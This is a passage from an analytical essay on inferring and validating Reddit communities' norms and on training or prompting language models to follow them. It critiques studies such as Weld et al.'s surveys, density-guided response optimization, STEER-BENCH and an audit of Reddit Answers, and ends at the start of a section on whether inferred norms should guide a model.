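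| Prediction | Does the model predict votes it has not seen? | A researcher tests it on comments left out of the training data |
| Recognition | Do members accept the norm as one that holds in their community? | Members of r/askscience say whether people object to anecdotes there |

A model could pass the first two checks and fail the third. Suppose it reports that members of r/askscience value confidence. Readers might agree that the comments it labels confident are confident, and those comments might score higher in new data. But members might say they upvote confident answers because these are usually correct, and that they would rather see an expert admit doubt than bluff.

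Most of the evidence so far comes from the first two checks. Goyal and colleagues had annotators look for GPT-4o's values in comments, and Park and colleagues had people rate their rewrites. They were mainly checking labels and wording.

### Why votes and written rules are partly circular

Researchers can test a pattern on held-out votes, which they set aside during training, to check that it wasn't a fluke of the training sample. This test can't show whether they have interpreted the pattern correctly, because the same kinds of people cast both sets of votes under the same conditions.

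Suppose people in a forum post jokes within minutes but take an hour to write serious answers. Early comments get more votes, so a model trained on last year's votes learns that jokes do well. It then correctly predicts that jokes will do well this year. A researcher might take this success as proof that members value humour, but the jokes' earlier posting times raised their votes in both years. Collecting more votes would make the researcher more confident without correcting the mistake.

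Comparing inferred norms with written rules is circular in other ways. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-4o each subreddit's description before asking why a comment was popular, so a match between its answers and that description is weak confirmation. Norms inferred from removals should match the rules even if most members dislike those norms, because moderators both write the rules and remove the comments. A rule page also can't confirm unwritten norms, so counting matches with the rules mostly confirms norms that researchers had less need to infer because they were already written down.

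Both checks are still useful for screening, since a supposed norm that doesn't predict new votes may not be worth members' time. But Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, point out that rules and removals capture only the values that moderators put into practice and can't measure how far members disagree, so they asked the members.

### What members say they value

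In their survey, 2,769 people answered questions about 2,151 subreddits. Each person named up to three subreddits they considered themselves a member of. For each of nine values, they rated the subreddit's current state on an 11-point scale and said whether it should focus on that value more, less or about as much as now. They also ranked the nine values by importance.

The nine values came from an earlier study by the same researchers. *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (2021) collected 1,481 free-text answers from 212 Reddit users about 627 subreddits and sorted them into nine categories with 29 subcategories. Unlike Schwartz's list, these categories were based on users' own words. Some of the users complained that people downvote comments merely because they disagree with them.

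In the larger survey, quality of content was the most important value on average, while community size and democracy (members having a say in moderators' decisions) were generally the least important. Safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, ranked in the middle on average, but first in 171 communities and last in 176. Many of those results probably reflect only one or two people, since only 404 communities had three or more responses.

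Members of the same subreddit also disagreed most about how safe it was. A typical answer was 2.67 points away from the subreddit's average for safety, compared with 1.81 points for the other values. Weld and colleagues think people who have been harassed probably see their communities as less safe. If 18 members rate a forum's safety at 8 and two harassed members rate it at 1, the average is 7.3. That average would support an inference that members find the forum safe, even though the two members for whom safety matters most do not.

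People who had joined Reddit within the past year saw their communities more favourably than those who had been there for at least five years. They rated content quality 0.55 points higher and trustworthiness 0.74 higher. Weld and colleagues take this as a sign that subreddits absorb newcomers well, but acknowledge that they surveyed only people who considered themselves members. Newcomers who had a bad experience and left would not have been in the sample.

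### Where moderators and members differ

Weld and colleagues compared moderators with other members of the same subreddit. Moderators rated their communities as less democratic (5.57 against 6.51) and ranked democracy lower (an average place of 7.22 out of 9, against 5.84). They ranked safety and members' engagement with one another higher than other members did.

Both moderators and other members in the study apparently wanted their communities to be more democratic on average, but moderators wanted a smaller increase. The average desired change was +0.15 for moderators and +0.35 for other members, on what appears to be a scale from −1 (less) to +1 (more). This makes the study's best-known figure, that moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do, easy to misread. Still, more than twice as many moderators as other members wanted less democracy.

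The 2024 survey of 115 moderators by Lambert and colleagues also suggests that moderators and users have different priorities. The moderators most often mentioned civility and other prosocial behaviour, while the 212 users most often mentioned quality. A norm inferred from removals may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary members care about civility. The difference could also arise because moderators see abuse that they remove before most members read it. Some moderators in the survey, however, said they would rather highlight what the community prefers than decide for themselves what deserves a reward.

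These surveys are useful for checking a list of values, as Goyal and colleagues did with theirs. But a value is broader than a norm, and a member who ranks quality first may or may not think anecdotes lower it. The surveys also had no questions about normative expectations, which are respondents' beliefs about what other members think people ought to do.

Weld and colleagues also tested whether public data could replace their survey. They used 14 features of each subreddit, such as its age and size, to predict whether it was in the top or bottom quarter for a given value. The average AUC was 0.667, and using 74 features did not improve it. The task was fairly easy because it left out the middle half of subreddits. A language model that reads the comments might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that members' values are easy to infer from public data.

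### Moderators working with a predicted score

*Mind Your Ps and Qs* describes what moderators did when a tool showed them a model's prediction beside each contribution. Lambert and colleagues, who built the tool, trained models on past scores from three subreddits to predict whether a post or comment would score in the top quarter or the bottom half. The models had an average AUC of 0.75 for posts and only 0.60 for comments. The tool split the range of predictions into five equal parts, labeled from "highly undesirable" to "highly desirable".

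The researchers contacted 49 moderation teams with more than 2,000 members, and five moderators took part. Each saw a private copy of 105 posts and their comments from a subreddit they moderated. In a one-hour session, they had to find two posts and two comments they wanted to see more of, then reward them while explaining their thinking aloud.

Four of the five used the predictions to sort or filter the posts. When choosing what to reward, they relied more on the content, the author's history and their own judgement. Four of the 13 posts and about 30% of the comments they picked had one of the two "undesirable" labels.

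Lambert and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that moderators didn't simply defer to the model. But the predictions also seem to have had little to do with the moderators' choices. The two "undesirable" labels should cover about 40% of contributions, so 13 posts picked at random would include about five with those labels. Thirteen posts are too few to distinguish four from five, and any preference for posts with good labels could have come from the sorting and filtering.

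One moderator said that heavily upvoted posts reflect a "silent lurking majority" who favour things they can take in quickly, while good content takes longer to read. If so, the model could correctly predict what voters like while the moderator is also right about what the forum is for. But when a prediction differed from their own judgement, the participants often assumed the model was wrong instead of considering that members might disagree with them. The study didn't ask members, so it couldn't show which explanation was right.

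The labels made this confusion more likely. A low predicted score isn't evidence that a post is undesirable, and Lambert and colleagues now recommend wording such as "likely to be well received". They also suggest showing the predicted reception, the actual reaction and the moderators' endorsement separately. The same distinction would help in reports of inferred norms, where "members upvote this" often becomes "members think people should do this".

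### Inferring members' opinions from their comments

Surveys are slow and reach few people. Borenstein and colleagues also fairly object that the people who answer may not be typical. Researchers can instead collect the opinions members have already posted about how moderators run their community.

For the 5,225 subreddits in their study of rules, Leibmann and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 to find 3.8 million posts and comments about moderators and governance and to classify their sentiment. On average, 11% were positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative.

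After adjusting for a community's size and topic, they found that rules telling people what to do were associated with more favourable comments about governance, while rules telling people what not to do were associated with less favourable ones. They also compared comments before and after 6,645 occasions when a community added a rule. Shortly after the change, the share of positive comments was 0.61 percentage points higher and the share of negative ones 0.77 points lower. These differences had disappeared after about six months.

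Measuring sentiment toward moderators with a classifier could help a researcher decide which inferred norms to check with members. If complaints about moderators rise after they start enforcing an unwritten norm, members may not share it. But the classifier's labels need their own check. Members who are content with a norm also have little reason to discuss it, and someone who fully supports the norm can still complain about a moderator's manner.

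Moderators can remove criticism of themselves as well. Leibmann and colleagues think this is unlikely to bias the results, because an earlier study found that discussion of governance made up less than 1% of removed content. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the discussion about moderators was removed. Suppose moderators remove 5,000 comments, 40 of which criticise them, while 100 comments about moderators stay up. Criticism is then 0.8% of what they removed, but they removed 40 of the 140 comments about themselves, or 29%. Since Chandrasekharan and colleagues found a widespread norm against criticising moderators, a researcher should estimate what share of comments about moderators was removed before treating the remaining comments as members' opinion.

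### Drawing up norms through discussion

Another approach is to bring people together to work out what they expect. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) call this elicitation, in contrast to inferring values from people's choices. They define norms much as Bicchieri does. They wanted to know how people from historically marginalised groups in the United States thought a chatbot should behave.

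The process had four stages:

1. Experts on hateful speech listed themes that mattered to each group. The researchers used a language model to generate conversations on these themes between a user and a chatbot, and chose ones that were neither harmless nor obviously toxic.
2. Forty-four people took part in eight 90-minute focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. They rated the chatbot's replies in advance on a seven-point scale of appropriateness, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again anonymously.
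3. Two researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into rules. When someone said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", for instance, they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Merging similar rules left 38.
4. Outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

Community members can give reasons in a discussion that they can't give by voting. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that he was no longer eligible. A participant objected that a reply like this could discourage someone from going to university. A downvote could also have meant that the reply was inaccurate, rude or badly written.

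The first group in each pair also discussed which themes were missing, and the researchers added those themes to the second group's conversations. This is a simple way to address the gaps in fixed scales and value lists.

STELA would need some changes before researchers could use it to check a subreddit's norms. Its participants shared a demographic category but weren't members of a community that already had norms for chatbots, so they were closer to proposing norms than describing ones they already upheld. Because discussion can also change people's minds, the ratings from before the discussion matter more for checking an inferred norm. The later ratings suggest what members might agree to after hearing one another.

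The participants didn't vote on the final rules either. A rule went into the set even if only one of the two researchers had noted it, so some of the 38 may rest on a single person's remark. Sending all 44 participants the list and asking which rules they endorsed would have taken little effort and shown how widely they shared each one.

### Whom to ask

A check on a single subreddit should cover people with different relationships to it, and the researcher should report their answers separately:

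- Regulars know how others react, but may have forgotten what surprised them at first.
- Newcomers can say which expectations they have noticed and which they learned by breaking them.
- Lurkers, who read without posting, may cast many of the votes but leave no comments in the log.
- Moderators know what they remove and why.
- People who left may have disliked the norms that everyone who stayed accepts.

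Regulars are the easiest to find because their names appear often in the log. To reach lurkers, a researcher could ask the moderators to pin an invitation in the forum. People who left are harder to reach, but some accounts that have stopped posting in one subreddit will still be active in others. Someone who left because of harassment may not welcome a message about the community, so the invitation should be easy to ignore.

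Weld and colleagues found that a subreddit's averages became fairly stable at about 15 responses. Fifteen responses per group is a reasonable minimum for a rough average, but too few to compare groups precisely. Pooling the groups would hide the differences the survey is meant to find and let the largest group dominate the result. In most forums, that group is probably the lurkers if the researcher can reach them, and the regulars if not.

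### What to ask

The survey should begin with pairs of real comments, before any question reveals which norm the researcher has in mind. Members see two replies to the same post and choose the one that fits better in their community. They shouldn't see the scores, the authors or the model's ranking, and the two replies should appear in random order. They should also be able to answer that neither fits better, because a forced choice can make an irrelevant trait look like a norm.

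The result depends on which pairs the researcher uses. If one comment in each pair is an insult and the other is helpful, nearly any model will pick the same comment as members. The researcher should include close pairs, and pairs in which the inferred norm conflicts with ordinary good manners, such as a rude joke that the model predicts members will prefer. If two comments differ in several ways, members' preference won't show which difference mattered, so in at least some pairs the comments should be alike in length, accuracy and topic.

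After the pairs, separate questions can ask about behaviour, approval and expectations. For anecdotes in r/askscience, they might be:

- Out of 100 answers here, about how many rely on a personal anecdote?
- Do you disapprove when somebody answers with an anecdote?
- Out of 100 regular members, how many do you think would say they disapprove?
- If you learned that hardly anybody disapproved, would you be more willing to post one?

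The first question is about the descriptive norm and the second about the injunctive norm. The third asks people to guess how regulars would answer the second, which approximates a normative expectation. The researcher can compare these guesses with regulars' actual answers and could pay people for accurate guesses, as in Krupka and Weber's procedure. The fourth is a rough test of Bicchieri's condition that people follow a social norm only because of what they expect of others. It is the weakest of the four because people aren't always good at predicting what they would do.

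Members also need a chance to reject the researcher's categories. They could first explain some of their choices in their own words, then see a list of inferred norms and mark each as true here, true but badly worded, or not a norm here. The list should include decoys, such as norms inferred for a different subreddit. People tend to agree with plausible statements, so if members accept 70% of the inferred norms but also 60% of the decoys, the 70% is weak evidence that the norms are right. Finally, the researcher should ask members what the list is missing.

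### A worked example

Suppose a model has ranked comments by how well they fit a subreddit's norms. A researcher draws 200 pairs of these comments and shows each pair to one randomly chosen member. In 130 of the pairs, the member prefers the comment the model ranked higher. For simplicity, assume every member states a preference.

Agreement = 130 / 200 = 0.65

Standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

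95% interval = 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.034 ≈ 0.58 to 0.72

Guessing would give 50%, which is well outside the interval, so the ranking has captured something about what members prefer.

The interval assumes that the 200 answers are independent. They won't be if 20 members judge ten pairs each, because a member who likes sarcasm will tend to like it every time. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per member and ρ is the correlation between one member's answers. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the interval widens to about 56% to 74%. Using the same comment in several pairs would widen it further.

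Whether 65% is good depends on how often members agree with one another. To measure this, the researcher shows each pair to a second member. Suppose that in every pair, a share p of members prefers the more popular comment. Two members agree if both choose it or both choose the other one:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible ranking always picks the more popular comment, so it agrees with a randomly chosen member a share p of the time. Solving for p gives:

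p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| How often two members agree (A) | Best possible agreement with one member (p) | What 65% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | The ranking is almost as good as it could be, but members share few preferences |
| 70% | 82% | The ranking misses much of what members share |
| 90% | 95% | Members have clear preferences and the ranking is a poor guide to them |

If the split varies from pair to pair, the best possible figure is somewhat lower than the one in the table. The first row shows that a model can predict slight preferences almost perfectly even when community members hardly agree about anything, so its success doesn't establish a norm.

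The researcher should also show the same pairs to people from another subreddit. If they too agree with the ranking 65% of the time, the model has probably learned what Reddit users like in general.

### Interpreting a mismatch

When members' answers don't match the inferred norm, the model may be wrong, but there are other explanations:

| Result | Possible explanation | What could help to decide |
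|---|---|---|
| Members' choices fit the ranking, but they reject the stated norm | The label names the wrong trait, or the norm has no standard wording | Have members reword it, then test whether the new wording predicts choices in new pairs |
| Members endorse the stated norm, but choose comments that break it | They hold it as an ideal, or it is too vague to apply | Ask for an example of a comment that breaks it |
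| Members dislike a trait that gets upvotes | Outsiders or lurkers cast the votes, or position inflated the scores | Compare threads that reached Reddit's front page with ones that didn't |
| Moderators accept the norm and members reject it | Moderators enforce a norm of their own | Report it as the moderators' norm |
| Regulars accept the norm and newcomers don't | Newcomers haven't learned it, or it is dying out | Ask the same newcomers again after several months |
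| Members don't hold the view themselves but think that most others do | Pluralistic ignorance, or an unrepresentative sample | Compare guesses with actual answers in each group |

The last case is the hardest to detect from a log. Suppose that 30% of regulars in r/askscience say they disapprove of anecdotes, but the average member guesses that 70% do. Members avoid posting anecdotes, and some downvote the few that appear because they think the forum expects it. A model would infer that members disapprove of anecdotes. This would be wrong about most members' own opinions, but right that members expect disapproval. The inference would therefore look wrong if members were asked only for their own opinions, and correct if they were asked only what they think others disapprove of.

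A gap between 30% and 70% could have causes other than pluralistic ignorance. The regulars who feel most strongly may have ignored the survey, or respondents may have wanted to seem tolerant. Some may have been thinking of the moderators when they guessed what regulars would say. A researcher could check for these problems by comparing people who answered at once with those who needed a reminder, and by asking a few respondents whom they had in mind.

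The researcher should finish measuring expectations before sharing the results with the community. If members learn that only 30% of regulars object to anecdotes, some will probably start posting them, and those who objected may speak up.

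## Training and prompting models to follow a community's norms

Researchers can put a norm that members have confirmed, such as "don't answer with anecdotes", into a prompt as an instruction. Because they can't do this with a norm that has no standard wording, they usually convey it through examples. In preference training, each example is a pair of replies to the same post, one of which suits the community better.

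Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, starts with a copy of a language model and many such pairs. It adjusts the copy's weights so that the better reply in each pair becomes more probable, relative to the worse one, than it was in the original model. If A is the better reply and B the worse one, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(new probability of A / old probability of A) − log(new probability of B / old probability of B)])

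The constant β limits how far the model moves from the original. Suppose β is 1. Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to about 0.22.

The formula doesn't represent why A is better, so if the better replies happen to be longer, the model will learn to write longer replies, whether or not the community cares about length.

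### Pairs from votes

Past votes are the most direct source of preference pairs. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million pairs of answers to questions in 187 subreddits. They paired two comments only if the later one had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one. This keeps a comment from being preferred just because it was posted earlier, but it doesn't remove the effects of herding.

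The researchers trained models on five groups of related subreddits and put the subreddit's name before each question. A single model could then learn that users of r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, while r/History doesn't require them. When raters judged which replies would get more upvotes in a given subreddit, they chose those of the model trained with names 46.5% of the time and those of a model trained without names 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 judged the replies to be worse when the model was given the name of a random subreddit from the same group.

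The ratings only partly reflect members' judgment, since 42% of the raters were new to the subreddit they were judging. When Kumar and colleagues trained models to predict which of two comments had more upvotes, adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Most of what a model learns from votes may therefore be common to related subreddits.

Park and colleagues' preference predictors could also supply pairs by scoring two rewrites of the same comment. But all these methods need votes, which many communities don't have.

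### Pairs without labels

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) try to do without votes or other labels. They had in mind communities like eating-disorder support groups, where asking people to rate replies could distress them and outsiders might misjudge what is appropriate. Their method assumes that the replies a community accepts resemble one another, so a new reply is more likely to be acceptable if it is close to many previously accepted ones. They call this closeness "acceptance density".

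The method has four steps:

1. A model converts past posts and the replies to them into embeddings.
2. For a new post, the program finds the 150 past posts with the most similar embeddings and collects the replies to them.
3. It measures how close each candidate reply to the new post is to those past replies.
4. It labels the candidate with the higher density "preferred" and the one with the lower density "dispreferred". DPO then trains on these pairs as if people had labelled them.

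The second step matters because a community may welcome sympathy under one post and blunt correction under another. The third step uses a kernel density estimate:

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the candidate's embedding, the xⱼ are the embeddings of the k past replies, and ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between x and xⱼ. Each past reply contributes nearly 1 if it is close to the candidate and almost nothing if it is far away. The width σ, which the researchers set from the median distance between embeddings, determines what counts as far. They use the logarithm of the density, which ranks candidates in the same order as the density itself.

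Suppose there are only three past replies and σ is 1:

| Candidate | Distances from the past replies | Contributions | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.88, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.70 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.61, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.25 |

A becomes the preferred reply and B the dispreferred one. Nobody has judged either of them.

### Are typical replies approved replies?

Gerard and Volkova tested the ranking on pairs of Reddit comments with known votes. The supervised model in the last column was trained on labelled pairs.

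| Subreddit | Density among all replies | Density among replies to similar posts | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

Density among replies to similar posts agreed with the votes in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 65% to 80% for the supervised model and 50% for guessing. That is a good result for a method that uses no vote data, although it was only slightly better than guessing in r/askculinary.

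However, the past replies in this test included both the preferred and the dispreferred comments from the training data. "Acceptance density" was therefore closer to a measure of what people commonly write, a descriptive norm. In the test, the more typical of two replies was usually, but not always, the more popular one. If a forum were full of unpopular guesses, the method would train a model to guess.

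Comments still visible on Reddit have survived moderation, so the community has accepted them in a weak sense, but the method can't distinguish what members welcome from what they tolerate. One could test this by calculating density twice, once from high-scoring replies and once from low-scoring ones. If both versions predicted votes equally well, the method would be measuring typicality rather than approval.

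Density could also predict votes because it favours replies that stay on topic. A comment about yeast will be close to past replies about yeast, and in a thread about bread it will probably score higher than an off-topic comment. This may partly explain why comparing only replies to similar posts worked better than comparing all replies. Staying on topic is a norm nearly everywhere, so detecting it reveals little about what sets one community apart.

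*Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) found that Reddit comments were better received when their style resembled the community's, but not when their topics did. Gerard and Volkova used embeddings designed mainly to capture meaning, which may place a joke and a serious answer on the same subject close together. Comparing pairs of rewrites that differ only in tone would show whether density changes with tone.

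Density agreed with the votes more often when one comment had far more votes than the other. Gerard and Volkova argue that their result therefore can't come from a fixed bias towards certain replies, but such a bias could produce the same pattern. If density simply favoured detailed replies and voters liked detail too, pairs with lopsided votes would more often contain one detailed reply and one careless one, so accuracy would still rise with the size of the gap.

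Rewarding typical replies may also make a model's writing more uniform. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier findings that chatbots write less varied text than the base models they come from, partly because people's preference ratings favour familiar text. The density method favours familiar text by design. In r/askscience, an expert who corrects a popular misconception may be the only person in the thread giving that answer, and the density method would give their reply a lower score for it.

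### Results in communities without labels

Gerard and Volkova next tested whether training on density pairs changed a model's preferences. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, and checked how often it gave the more popular of two Reddit replies a higher probability. They report the results as a percentage of what DPO achieved with real labels, which can make them look better than they are. If DPO with real labels reached 70% accuracy, a model that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time and score 71%.

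They then applied the method to eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and to Russian-language communities on the social network VK that document an ongoing conflict. Three language models compared its replies with those of other versions of the model, using real replies from the community for reference. The table shows how often the judges preferred the density-trained version:

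| Community | Against the model without community training | Against the model with examples in the prompt | Against ordinary fine-tuning on community text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column is the most important because it compares the density method with ordinary fine-tuning, which is simpler and uses the same text. The density method won 53.8% to 57.6% of these comparisons. For the Reddit community, Gerard and Volkova report 58.8% in their text but 53.8% in their table. The table's figure has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the advantage for that community could be close to zero.

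In one example, someone on the verge of a binge asked for help. The fine-tuned model repeated that it was sorry, while the density-trained model mentioned the person's progress and suggested they pause and breathe. The second reply is clearly better, but the judges were general-purpose chatbots, and the reply resembles what such a chatbot would write.

To check the model judges, the researchers had three experts per community, who weren't necessarily members of it, assess a total of 200 examples. The judges agreed with the majority of experts in 78% of cases, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46). But the experts compared a model's reply with a real member's reply. Choosing between two machine-written replies is probably harder, so the 78% may not apply to the results in the table. Random errors by the judges would make the method's advantage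 look smaller, but a shared bias toward gentle, tidy prose could create a false advantage.

### Where the density method fails

Ranking two candidate replies by density always puts one above the other, even if both are bad. Gerard and Volkova give an example from an eating-disorder community, where someone defended buying semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. A real member answered that nobody could guarantee its safety. The two candidate replies in training were a confused question from a supposed pharmacist and a definition of the keto diet, and the method ranked the definition higher.

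Neither candidate was close to anything the community had accepted, so the difference in density wasn't evidence of a preference, but DPO treated it as one. Discarding pairs in which both densities are very low would be an obvious safeguard, but it wouldn't help with replies that are both typical and harmful. If members of a forum often encourage one another to skip meals, replies that do the same will have a high density.

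Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation. It also leaves out lurkers and former members. Organised groups could manipulate it by flooding a forum with the replies they want a model to learn. They call it an "analytical instrument" that isn't ready for deployment without the community's consent, oversight and a way for people to object.

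They recommend it only for stable communities with established norms, enough text, and values that fit the model's purpose. Small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need people to supply the labels. This excludes many of the communities that lack labels. The text requirement may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since in the Reddit test the method came within 5% of its best accuracy with 50 to 1,450 training pairs.

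### Turning comments into questions and answers

Preference pairs mostly teach a model how to reply, but other researchers have tried to teach models what a community thinks. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments on the same topic from several subreddits. GPT-4o wrote questions that the subreddits would answer differently, along with each subreddit's answer. For a question on how to tax legal marijuana, for example, its answer for r/Liberal favoured spending the revenue on public services, while its answer for r/Anarcho_Capitalism favoured little or no tax.

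The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on these answers for each of five political and three diet subreddits. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had written in the same way. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B, politics | Llama-3.1-8B, diet | GPT-3.5, politics | GPT-3.5, diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
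| 300 relevant comments in the prompt | 21.7% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 59.1% |
| Subreddit's name in the prompt | 61.6% | 65.8% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 60.2% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning and the name | 63.0% | 67.8% | 60.5% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning did far better than putting 300 comments in the prompt, but the long prompt was a weak baseline because Llama often responded to it with irrelevant text. Simply naming the subreddit did nearly as well as fine-tuning, except with GPT-3.5 on politics, and fine-tuning lost even that advantage when the test covered topics absent from the training data. Apparently the models could already roughly approximate the views of people in these subreddits, or at least GPT-4o's estimate of those views.

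GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o's stereotype of a community. Each question also has only one answer per subreddit, which leaves out members who disagree. The answers are mostly opinions rather than norms, so a model could know that r/Liberal wants to spend marijuana taxes on health and still write in a way its members dislike.

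### How well prompting works

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-BENCH*, extended this approach to 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree. They tested 13 models on about 5,500 multiple-choice questions, again written by GPT-4o from members' comments. Llama-3.3-70B got the best score, 64.6%, when its prompt included the subreddit's name and 12 examples on the same topic. It scored 54.9% with no information about the community.

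That starting score suggests that some questions have the same correct answer for r/Parenting and r/childfree, and so don't test adaptation. A model that isn't told which community it is answering for has no basis for answering differently for the two. If their correct answers always differed, it could be right only about half the time.

The gain from the examples may be inflated too. GPT-4o wrote the examples and the questions from the same batches of comments, so an example could reveal the answer to a question. Naming the subreddit without giving any examples brought Llama-3.3-70B to 60.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 62.0%, which was Claude's best result with any prompt.

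Chen and colleagues compare the models' 65% with 81% for human experts, but the two figures measure different things. The 81% is a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between GPT-4o's answers and the combined answers of four people familiar with Reddit. These people chose between two options, while the models chose among four. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0.815 corresponds to about 91% raw agreement if the two options are equally common. People may well be better at this task, but we can't tell by how much from these numbers.

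The models are from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind the best of late 2026. Newer models appear to have no published scores. A higher score would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that a model understands the communities better or that it agrees with GPT-4o more often.

In *STEER-BENCH*, most of the models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned did worse than the same models with examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 56.5% after fine-tuning and 60.7% with examples. But in *VASTU*, Goyal and colleagues predicted popular comments better by training models than by prompting them. The amount of data may explain the difference, since *STEER-BENCH* had 200 to 500 training examples per community and *VASTU* had thousands of comments. The tasks also differ. A few examples can reveal a community's opinion on a topic, but a model may need thousands of votes to learn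 the small patterns that make a comment popular.

### What Reddit's own system selects

Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, finds relevant threads, selects comments from them and combines these into a single answer with quotations. Reddit doesn't present it as a tool for following any one community's norms, but the way it selects comments still determines which kinds of contribution people see.

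In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked a language model each of 10,000 questions three times. They based the questions on real posts from 20 subreddits where people seek advice or support, and compared the comments the model selected with others in the same threads.

Reddit Answers mostly selected comments that many people had already seen and liked. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of its thread and appeared 1.2 hours after the post, while the typical unselected comment had a higher score than 45% and appeared after 5.9 hours. About 92% of the selected comments replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. Reddit Answers therefore extends the advantage of early comments to people who never saw the thread.

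Formal comments were also more likely to be selected, and comments about personal experience less likely. These preferences became weaker but didn't disappear when the researchers compared comments with similar scores, positions and ages. The researchers also checked which traits went with higher scores in the same threads:

| Trait of a comment | Votes | Selection by Reddit Answers |
|---|---|---|
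| Formal language | Favoured | Favoured |
| Personal experience | Disfavoured | Disfavoured |
| Positive emotion | Disfavoured | Disfavoured |
| Negative emotion | Slightly favoured | No clear effect |
| Toxicity | Slightly favoured | No clear effect, but disfavoured among comments with similar visibility |

Reddit Answers therefore mostly favoured the same kinds of comments as voters did. The main difference is that voters slightly favoured toxic and negative comments, and Reddit Answers did not. The toxicity effect is tiny, and Goyal and colleagues found a similarly small effect in the opposite direction for posts in *The Language of Approval*, so these results are not good evidence that Reddit users like abuse.

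This comparison pools votes from thousands of subreddits, so the average could hide support forum members' preference for first-hand accounts. A single standard would suit r/askscience better than a forum where people go to hear from others with the same illness.

Comments that moderators had marked as official were almost never selected. This is understandable, since they are often reminders or notices that don't answer the question, but moderators also use them to explain their rules. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the comments in the threads but only 0.5% of those selected, so a reader of the selection would seldom see what a community had rejected.

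Reddit Answers then rewrites the comments it has selected. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the finished answers. A comment such as "I stopped taking it after a week because I couldn't sleep" may become general advice about side effects, so the reader can't tell that it came from one person. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also used few first-person words when they answered the same questions from web searches, so the pattern isn't unique to Reddit's system.

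A typical answer drew on about seven subreddits, and fewer than a fifth of its source posts came from the one where the question was originally asked. For questions from smaller subreddits, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. Someone with a question typical of r/auslegal, an Australian legal forum, may therefore get an answer shaped by what members of much bigger forums upvoted. The researchers could see only the system's questions, sources and answers, so they couldn't determine why it makes these choices. But the audit shows that using comments a community has upvoted isn't enough to preserve that community's way of answering.

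## Whether an inferred norm can tell a model how it should behave

Anyone who trains a model on what a community upvotes is assuming that the model ought to do what the community approves of. People rarely spell out the argument for this. It starts from the observation that members react well to some kind of comment, X, and it needs four premises:

- The measure is right: members are reacting to X itself and not to something that tends to accompany it, such as early posting.
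- The approval is considered: members would still approve of X if they knew the relevant facts and thought about it.
- The community has authority: it is entitled to decide this matter.
- The norm transfers: what suits a human member also suits an AI system.

If all four hold, a model in this community should do X.

It is fairly easy to justify a model giving absurd answers in r/shittyaskscience. Members plainly like these answers and know what they are voting for, nobody else has a claim to decide how a parody forum answers questions, and a joke can be funny whether a person or a model wrote it. But if members of another forum encourage one another to skip meals, it would be wrong for a model to join in, however accurately a researcher had measured their approval.

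### The case for following local norms

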